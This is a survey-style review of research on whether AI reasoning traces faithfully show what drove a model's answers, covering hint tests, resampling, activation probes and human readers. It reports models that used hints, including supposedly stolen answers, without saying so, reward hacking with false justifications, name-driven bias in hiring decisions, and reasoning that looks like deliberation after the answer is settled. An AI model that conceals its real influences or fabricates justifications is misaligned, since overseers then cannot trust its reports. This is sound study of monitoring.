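The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and the area averages it as the reader flags more steps. In the main test, on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking off, about 2% of steps were consequential, so a random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect reader could not score 1, because the labels are noisy. The researchers estimated the highest achievable score at about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict the labels given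 by the other half.

The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on benchmarks the critics had trained on and 0.080 on a new one. Judges did somewhat better on responses with wrong answers, but even there at most 19% of the steps they ranked highest were consequential. The critics did much better, though mainly on wrong answers:

| Measure | Final answer | Random | Critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
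| Area under the curve | Wrong | about 0.02 | 0.18–0.32 | about 0.6 |
| Area under the curve | Right | about 0.02 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in top 0.5% of steps, familiar benchmarks | Wrong | about 0.02 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Precision in top 0.5% of steps, familiar benchmarks | Right | about 0.02 | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |
| Precision in top 0.5% of steps, new benchmark | Wrong | about 0.02 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 |
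| Precision in top 0.5% of steps, new benchmark | Right | about 0.02 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.56 |

Some of the critics' success on wrong answers may be easy to achieve, because the step that matters in those responses is often the one that states the final answer, which any reader can recognise. Their better results on wrong answers also depend on the reward. When the critics had to find steps that changed the chance of a *correct* answer, their scores were lower overall, but relative to a random ranking they did at least as well on right answers as on wrong ones. On thinking traces, critics scored 0.037 to 0.066 on the benchmark they had trained on, against a ceiling of about 0.3.

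Larger judges did better, and frontier models, which Du and colleagues did not test, might do better still. But a critic with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion, which suggests that understanding the text was not the main limit. A step's advantage depends on what the model would have written otherwise, and the trace doesn't show that. To see that the remark about point A mattered, a reader would have to know how often the model finds the sign error without it.

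Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, found similar pairs of steps with a different test. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and made the model answer at once, both with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects. In one trace the model followed a correct self-check and recovered from the altered numbers, but in another it ignored an equally correct self-check and gave a wrong answer. About 35% of the steps that Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, wrote on MATH problems had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative, which may be too strong for some of them, since making the model answer at once understates the importance of plans it has not yet carried out.

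### A high value before the first step

Du and colleagues also used the value curves to study why thinking helps. They count the chance of a correct answer as high if it is confidently above 0.5, which takes at least 32 successes in 50 continuations. For the smallest model, turning thinking on raised the share of responses with a high chance at every step from 24% to 61%. They conclude that thinking helps mainly by leaving more problems "effectively solved before the response begins", rather than by helping the model discover answers along the way.

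The measurement doesn't support that conclusion, because a continuation from the first step includes all the reasoning that follows. If a model gets a long multiplication right 95% of the time when it writes out the steps, the value before the first step is 0.95, even if neither the text nor the activations contain the product yet. Du and colleagues accept that a step can be necessary without changing the value.

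Some rise in the starting values was also inevitable. The value before the first step is the model's accuracy on that question, so the average over all questions equals the model's overall accuracy. Anything that makes the model more accurate must raise that average by the same amount, wherever in the trace the model works out the answer. The distribution of the gain is more informative. Thinking made success dependable on many questions, when it could instead have raised many to a 50% chance and left later steps to determine the outcome.

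The 61% is probably a little high, because the dropped responses, which made up 19% of the total, were the longest and likely came from hard problems. If none of them had a high value throughout, the share would be 0.81 × 61%, or about 49%, which is still twice the share without thinking.

Testing whether a model has the answer early requires removing the later reasoning, for example by forcing an immediate answer or using a probe. Zhang and colleagues probed other Qwen models before the models had written anything, and found that reasoning training had improved the probes' accuracy far less than the accuracy of the written answers. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each answer at the end of every step, and found that models typically move from short-lived guesses to a stable answer partway through the trace, often in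 a single step. Both results are evidence against the idea that models usually solve the problem at the start.

A prompt can, however, settle the answer before the model starts reasoning. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking on, 100 online posts and asked whether each poster was in the wrong. 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, that share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. In the example they print, the model still weighs both sides at length, so a reader would see deliberation with or without the expert's opinion.

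### People as readers

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can identify which earlier sentence a given sentence depends on. They used 30 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school mathematics problems. To find the true dependencies, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again, always choosing the most probable token. If the new sentence meant something different, the original depended on the deleted one.

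Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences it depended on. As a hint, they also saw how the target sentence would begin if the correct sentence were missing. They were correct 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Education, familiarity with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

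In one problem, R1 had to calculate the price of 16 glasses when every second glass costs 60% of the usual $5. After working out a total of $64, it wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on the sentence that calculated the $3 discounted price. According to the test, it depended on the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went straight to stating the total.

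This example also shows a weakness of the test. If the model was almost equally likely to express doubt or to state the total, deleting any few words could change which it did, and the test would count a tiny change in probability as a causal link. Nobody could predict such links by reading, and they may not affect the answer. The low score therefore overstates how badly people understand the important parts of a trace. But such noise would push scores towards the 25% expected from guessing, and participants scored 20.9% on Qwen's traces, compared with 37.8% on R1's. The score for Qwen suggests that participants chose wrong sentences because they looked relevant.

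Annotators in *ReasoningFlow*, by Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), agreed closely on which steps of a trace support, check or contradict which others. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then tried to predict such links from the causal effects that Bogdan and colleagues measure by blocking attention, but this worked no better than picking the nearest earlier steps. The result shows that agreement between readers is no evidence that they have found the model's own dependencies. It doesn't prove that the annotated links are causally wrong, because attention blocking agrees only weakly with resampling.

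### What reading is good for

People are much better at finding a mistake in a reasoning trace than at finding the step that decided the answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants short traces from GPT-5 in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located a planted error 95.5% of the time. When they had to name the step that led most directly to the answer, their agreement was only 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format. The traces averaged about four steps, so the 95.5% figure is little evidence of how well people would find errors in traces with hundreds of steps.

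The text also contains some evidence about which steps are correct. Lee and colleagues found that, in mathematics and science, 78% of the steps that later received a positive comment in the model's reasoning were correct, compared with 46% of those that received a negative one. But in the study's annotations, about 80% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning, so an auditor who finds an error must still check whether the answer depended on it.

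Missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people overlooked omissions more often than other errors, and they examined reasoning less when they agreed with its answer. The three model judges in *C2-Faith* (2026) also gave too much credit to chains after researchers deleted middle steps, though one of those judges had produced the reference scores.

Showing people a trace doesn't necessarily help them reach better answers either. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 participants ten reasoning problems in the style of a law school admission test. Summaries of the model's reasoning increased trust but not performance, and long traces from an open-weight model worsened performance. Participants overestimated how well they had done whether or not they saw any reasoning.

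An auditor can use a trace to check a calculation or notice a stated plan without knowing which steps affected the answer. Showing that a particular sentence changed the model's answer requires an intervention. Process reward models, which score individual steps during training, can likewise learn to recognise a correct step from its text, but the text is a poor guide to how much that step contributed to the answer.

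For failed responses, a critic could reduce the amount of resampling needed by selecting which steps to check. In Du and colleagues' tests, more than half of the 0.5% of steps that critics ranked highest were consequential. About 2% of all steps were consequential, so this shortlist would still miss most of them. The critics were also given the correct answer, which an auditor of a new problem would not have.

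## Influences that the reasoning text leaves out

A chain of thought may leave out what decided the answer, so an auditor can check every step, find no mistake, and still miss it. These omissions are hard to study in ordinary use because nobody knows in advance what influenced the model. Researchers therefore usually introduce a known influence by adding a hint to the question, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

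### How the hint test works

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say A.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. They keep the cases in which the answer moves from A to B.
4. A second language model, the judge, reads the chain of thought from the hinted run and decides whether it mentions the hint's influence.

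The score is the share of these cases in which the text mentions the hint:

$$F=\frac{\text{answers that move to B with a CoT that mentions the hint}}{\text{all answers that move to B}}$$

Some answers would have changed even without the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that randomness and small changes in wording switched about 1% to 5% of answers, while hints typically switched 10% to 30%. When an answer switches by chance, the model has no influence from the hint to report, so counting these cases makes the faithfulness score too low.

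Moves to options that nobody suggested give an estimate of this noise. With $n$ options, let $p$ be the share of answers that move to the hinted option and $q$ the share that move to any of the $n-2$ remaining ones. If noise spreads evenly over the options, it accounts for $q/(n-2)$ of the moves to the hinted option, and the corrected score is

$$F_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{F}{1-\dfrac{q}{(n-2)\,p}}$$

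with a maximum of 1. Suppose a question has four options, 20% of answers move to B, and 4% move to C or D. Noise then explains 2 of the 20 points, and a raw score of 36% becomes 0.36/0.9 = 40%. The correction is too small if B was already the model's second choice, because noise would then favour B over C and D.

*CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, where a guess is unlikely to match the hint. It also uses only wrong hints and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint.

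A system can get a high score without disclosing more hints. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves this for a program that removes the hint and reruns the model whenever the explanation does not credit the hint. The rerun gives the unhinted answer, so the case is no longer counted. Only disclosed cases remain, and the score is a perfect 1. This may be a good way to stop hidden hints from affecting answers, but a score is hard to interpret without the number of answers that the hints changed.

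The test also leaves out cases where the answer stays the same. These made up 67% to 76% of cases in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, and many models failed to mention the hint there too. Some may have considered and rejected the hint without mentioning it, while others may have ignored it and so had nothing to mention.

### From ordinary models to reasoning models

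Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

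In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. They cut the chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from the part that was left. If further sentences no longer changed the answer, they took those sentences to be post-hoc reasoning, written after the conclusion was fixed. They warned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

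Chua and Evans then compared three reasoning models with ordinary ones. Their judge counted a hint as disclosed only if the text described its effect on the answer.

| Hint | Best ordinary model | QwQ | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 13% | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| A black square beside the right option in the examples and beside one option in the question | 3% | 17% | 35% | 25% |
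| A long argument for one option | 2% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| An answer that the model supposedly gave earlier | 0% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

V3, the ordinary DeepSeek model built on the same base as R1, scored 7% for the professor's opinion. When a user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model cited that question as the reason it changed its answer.

Long traces might mention hints more often just because they mention more of everything. To check this, Chua and Evans compared the results with a baseline in which models mention hints at random. The reasoning models did better than this baseline on every hint except the supposed earlier answer and "Are you sure?".

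Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models disclose hints less often because developers train them with reward models that rate the whole response. They asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, but only one of which disclosed the hint. Excluding ties, it preferred the one that didn't disclose it 63% to 71% of the time. A reward based only on the final answer would score both equally. But GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the reward models that companies use.

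### What more reinforcement learning did

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reached a less encouraging result in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six kinds of hint:

- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model had chosen this answer before
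- a visual pattern that marked the answer
- metadata that contained the answer
- grading code that revealed the answer
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

According to Anthropic's summary, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short text does not explain the omissions. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

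The researchers expected training on difficult problems to increase disclosure, because a model that relies more on its chain of thought might write down more of what influences its answer. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics and coding, with rewards for correct answers. The disclosure rate at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training.

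In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. Exploiting such hints is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the training environments, it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, and it often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer.

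Outcome rewards don't penalise a model for leaving a hint out of its reasoning text, and the model can copy the hint's answer letter without writing any steps. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions did not require a chain of thought, and that it might be harder for models to leave out their real reasoning on tasks that do.

### Newer models and the choice of judge

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. Young did not correct these rates for chance.

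Young judged the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 classified each trace by whether its reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as disclosure, and passed the remaining traces to three model judges.

| Hint | Disclosure according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure according to search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
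| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest disclosure rate by the search but the second-lowest by the judge. A likely reason is that a trace can mention the professor and then argue for the same option as if the opinion had played no part. The search counts this as disclosure, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the opinion may not.

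R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge and 94.8% with the other method, compared with 39% in Anthropic's experiment. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and one instructed the model to use the stolen answer. The judges also applied different criteria, and the hosted model may have changed. Comparing models within the same experiment is therefore more informative than any single disclosure rate.

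Young also searched the final answers for hint-related keywords, which appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as evidence that models suppress the information, but a short answer leaves out most of a trace anyway. The gap still matters for people who see only the answer.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

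Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. The researchers asked models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was further south, it reasoned from their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was further south, it wrote that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents, and again answered no. It gave this answer to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest a preference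 for "no" that appears in neither trace.

The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful only if three conditions held. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type. Finally, the correct answer to the version with lower accuracy had to go against this leaning.

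GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude's rate was slightly higher with the largest budget, because it invented grounds for answering yes or no to some questions it had previously declined to answer.

The low rates do not contradict Anthropic's result for the same Claude model. The 0.04% is a share of all pairs, most of which the model presumably answered without any bias, whereas the hint test counts only answers that changed. If a bias affects few answers, the rate will be low even if the model never discloses the bias.

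Arcuschin and colleagues also note that reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and that this could be the real reason its answers differ. But they found that probes could partly detect the bias in the activations before the reasoning began, which is evidence against this explanation.

### Moving hinted reasoning to an unhinted question

When a model chooses the professor's answer without mentioning the professor, its activations may have determined the answer independently of the written reasoning. Or the hint may have changed the written reasoning, and that reasoning may then have led to the answer. Macar and colleagues tested this by moving reasoning written with the hint into prompts without it.

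Researchers gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B MMLU questions, asking each one 100 times with a professor's wrong opinion as a hint and 100 times without it. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They transplanted the trace's first sentence and let the model finish 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

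The model gave the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more of the trace, and the rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The new prompt did not contain the hint, so the influence must have come from the transplanted text. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The hint therefore worked partly by making the model reconsider less, which a reader could hardly notice from a single trace.

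Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for reasoning that a hint has biased. At each step, the model chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back, and the hint makes some choices more likely. An auditor looking for a false statement may not find one, because the bias is spread over many reasonable-looking steps.

The researchers chose traces that finished with the hinted answer, so the end of each curve is uninformative. But the gradual rise before that is evidence against decoration, which should have had little effect until the text stated its conclusion. It is weaker evidence against post-hoc reasoning, because a model that settled on B at the start could write a one-sided case for B, which could also gradually move an unhinted model towards B. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly fit this description. They prefer "nudged" partly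 because hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, but this doesn't show what happens when hints do change it.

The gradual effect also differs from Duszenko's finding that whether a model gives in to a user often depends on a single sentence. In Duszenko's experiment, the user's suggestion stayed in the prompt, so one sentence mentioning it could make the model rely on it. Macar and colleagues had removed the hint, so a sentence could affect the answer only through its own content.

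Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the chain of thought the model writes for it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the hinted versions, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer. They compared

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

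averaged over the questions. The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the unhinted reasoning. The indirect effect keeps the unhinted question but swaps in the hinted reasoning, as in a transplant of the whole trace.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, three small ordinary models showed an indirect effect on every task, often about as large as the direct effect, even though the judge had found no mention of the hint in these traces. But when metadata gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the text written after a metadata hint even made the hinted answer less likely. Nudged reasoning thus describes the influence of an expert's opinion better than the influence of an answer the model can copy.

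The judge in these experiments was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did, and it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. Some of the traces marked as not mentioning the hint may therefore have done so.

### Names on a résumé

Macar and colleagues also studied an influence with more practical importance, the name on a résumé. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job and changed only the name, using names stereotypical of Black or white women or men. They used eight résumés for which the answer varied from run to run. Models almost never write that a name affected such a decision.

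For each combination of résumé and name, the researchers generated 500 chains of thought and resampled once from every sentence. One continuation gives little information about a single sentence's effect, so they grouped each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters by meaning and averaged the change in the interview rate within each cluster. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that most often led to a rejection.

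The largest difference in decisions was between Black women and white men. Sentences that appeared more often for the Black women's names tended to raise the chance of an interview, with a correlation of 0.25. In a separate regression, which kinds of sentence appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. The name seems to have changed which qualities of the same résumé the model mentioned, and those qualities then affected the decision.

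The 77.5% may overstate the role of the reasoning, because a regression on which sentences appear cannot separate sentences that changed the outcome from those that only accompany it. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time but causes almost no rejections, because the decision has already been made by then. The relationship was also statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

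Each trace could contain only true statements about the candidate and still be biased. The bias is visible only when someone compares many traces for different names.

### Does an omission make an explanation unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They argue that a chain is faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion causally depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. The hint tests show failures of disclosure. Their example of a failure of soundness is a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without noting the change.

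They are also concerned about how people use chains of thought. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model, as do 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. They recommend keeping chains of thought for communication, but checking them with causal tests before relying on them as explanations.

The definition of faithfulness that Barez and colleagues use combines whether the reasoning is sound with whether the text reports it accurately, so bad reasoning alone would make a report unfaithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, an accurate report of bad reasoning is faithful, and someone looking for a fault needs that kind of report. Barez and colleagues also require the text to be complete, but they don't require it to match the internal computation step by step.

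An earlier essay, nostalgebraist's *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), objected to how people interpreted the 2023 experiments. Nobody knows how a large model reaches its answers, so the experiments test whether the answer depends on anything besides the text, which is easier to check. The essay argues that this is a poor test of faithfulness. On an easy question, the text and the answer may both reflect something the model worked out in its first forward pass, in which case the text is accurate even though the answer doesn't depend on it.

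The essay makes a similar point about experiments that corrupt the text. Suppose someone took control of your voice and made you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then let you finish a sentence about the main language of Paris. If you said "French", you would count as unfaithful in the experiment. Researchers who edit features inside a network have the same problem, because later parts of the network often compensate for the change, but they don't abandon the method for that reason.

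The essay's author later called its account of Turpin and colleagues' study confused, but stood by the overall conclusion. The essay also expected serious unfaithfulness mainly where training pushes against revealing the real reasoning, and this claim has held up less well. Anthropic says the reward in its reward-hacking experiment depended on the chosen answer, with no penalty for mentioning the hints, yet the model rarely mentioned them.

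Zaman and Srivastava replied to Barez and colleagues directly. They argue that many omissions reflect incompleteness, because text has to compress a computation spread over a whole network. As evidence, they sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ traces that reach the hinted answer mention it, this chance is

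$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor's opinion, at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint close to 90% of the time. But this is weak evidence, because the measure almost has to rise with the number of traces, $k$. If each trace had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would contain at least one mention 81% of the time, yet a user who reads one trace would still miss the hint nine times out of ten. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the curves stayed nearly flat for other hints, but they would also be flat if models hardly ever mention those hints.

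Their distinction between an incomplete account and a false one is still useful, and other measures support the need for it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures faithfulness without using hints. It works out which earlier steps logically support each step, then estimates how much the model's predictions also depend on steps outside that support. The larger the share of such dependence, the less faithful the trace. At the level of the answer, unfaithfulness by this measure went with greater uncertainty but had little consistent relationship with correctness. However, every term in the measure takes the question as given, so a trace could score as faithful and still leave out a hint in the question that decided the answer.

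### Clues that take work to read

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether models still fail to mention a hint when they need their chain of thought to use it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical. It kept only problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts without the hint, so a correct answer with the hint was strong evidence that the model had used it.

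The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a note about a code change gives the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. To measure difficulty, they estimated the probability that a model would give the clue's answer without writing any reasoning. They called a clue trivial if this probability was 99% or more, and counted it as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1% or less. The three clues that METR took from Anthropic's experiments were trivial for every model tested.

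METR used two standards: strict faithfulness, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, and relaxed faithfulness, which also accepts text that shows every major step in working the clue out. For example, if a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, and later add 7 to get 23. This meets only the relaxed standard, because the text shows the calculation but gives a false account of where it came from.

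By the strict standard, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. By the relaxed standard, METR found only three possible failures in 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought. METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the model had used a clue. The o3 judge detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial. It correctly identified 96.2% of the runs without a clue.

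This is strong evidence that the steps of a long calculation appear in the text, as expected from the limits on serial computation. The detection result is harder to generalise. The model could not solve these problems, so a correct answer without a proper derivation was suspicious. Neither outcome of a decision about a résumé would be suspicious in this way, because plausible reasons exist for both. The detector would also raise about 38 false alarms for each real case if one run in 1,000 used a clue.

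METR also wrote a special prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Anthropic had met a similar problem when testing Claude Opus 4. This prompt could have made the models mention the clues more often, too. Modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning did not change the overall result.

### Which claims survive

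Barez and colleagues are right that a chain of thought is not sufficient. A name, a letter or an expert's opinion can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in the chain of thought, so the lack of a mention is poor evidence that there was no influence. The claim that a chain of thought is not necessary is also true, because a researcher can sometimes explain an answer from the activations alone, as Lindsey and colleagues did for 36 + 59, but this claim matters less.

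The evidence suggests that the reasoning text helps produce the answer, even though it can leave out influences. Reasoning written by a model that saw a hint changes the answers of a model that never saw it, and models seldom work out a difficult clue without writing the steps. If using an influence would take a long calculation, its absence from the text is therefore evidence that the model did not use it. But when the model could use the influence in one forward pass, an auditor has to change the suspected factor, such as the name on the résumé, and compare the answers over many runs.

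## What activations reveal before the text says it

On an easy question, a probe can sometimes read a model's final answer from its activations before the model has written anything. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in DeepSeek-R1, on a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". As soon as the prompt ended, a probe gave option B a probability of over 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

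### How to probe along a trace

The researchers trained their probes in three steps:

1. They had the model answer thousands of multiple-choice questions, and recorded its activations at every token and the letter it finally chose.
2. They cut each trace at random points and trained the probe to predict that letter from the activations up to the cut.
3. On new questions, they ran the probe at successive positions, which gave a changing set of probabilities for A, B, C and D.

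The probe learns to predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

A probe that saw only one token's activations was right 32% of the time, averaged over positions, when guessing would give about 25%. The model apparently does not keep its answer available at every token. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which take a weighted average over all positions so far. In its simplest form, with $h_j$ for the activations at position $j$ in one layer, such a probe computes

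$$p_t=\text{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{j\le t}a_j h_j+b\Big),\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{q\cdot h_i}}$$

Training determines $q$, which sets how much weight each position gets, and $W$ and $b$, which turn the weighted average into scores. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The best attention probe for R1 reached 88%.

### Checking that the probe does not solve the problem

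A powerful probe might compute the answer from the model's representation of the question, even if the model had not. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels. It reached only 28%, and they conclude that their probes read out existing information. But this control is weak because a probe trained on random labels has nothing to learn, so it would fail even if the same kind of probe could solve the questions after training on real labels.

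Questions the model gets wrong are a better test, because a probe that solved the problem itself would tend to give the correct answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, ran an attention probe on Qwen3-8B and looked at 102 questions the model had answered incorrectly. The probe gave the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

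Another useful control is a classifier given only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) used one in a study of models that can decide not to act. Scores are the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The text-only classifier scored 0.63. Activation probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored 0.64 to 0.68, which is not significantly better. A probe at the end scored 0.98, but it may only be picking up what the model has just written.

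### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues studied R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used a corrected version of MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. They compared the probe with two other ways to predict the final answer from part of a trace, forced answering and a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to favour. They instructed it not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

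Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* calls reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing what looks like step-by-step deliberation without disclosing that confidence. The summary, by the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, says the term does not imply deception.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor took much longer to reach the same accuracy. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over a trace and averaged the difference. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning was partly performative even on hard questions.

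This measure is less informative about individual steps than it may seem, because a curve's average slope depends only on where the curve starts and ends. If the probe goes from 60% to 100% and the monitor from 20% to 100%, their slopes differ by 0.4, the size of the probe's initial lead, whatever happens in between.

The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA without further training, so poor transfer could explain some of the low early accuracy there. But it can't be the main explanation for R1, because forced answering needs no training and gave almost the same result (0.010).

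The gap on MMLU shows that the answer is available much earlier than it appears in the text. It doesn't mean that only the activations could reveal the answer. A monitor allowed to solve the questions would predict many of R1's answers correctly, because both models usually get easy questions right.

Difficulty also depends on the model, because a small model more often has to work out answers that a large one can recall. In the smaller models trained on R1's traces, the best probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for the full R1.

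### Does "wait" mean that the model is unsure?

R1 and gpt-oss-120b changed course less often when the probe's confidence stayed high, which suggests that performative reasoning is not entirely for show. The researchers picked out the 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. In these traces, R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or otherwise changed course 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The figures for gpt-oss-120b were 0.053 and 0.096.

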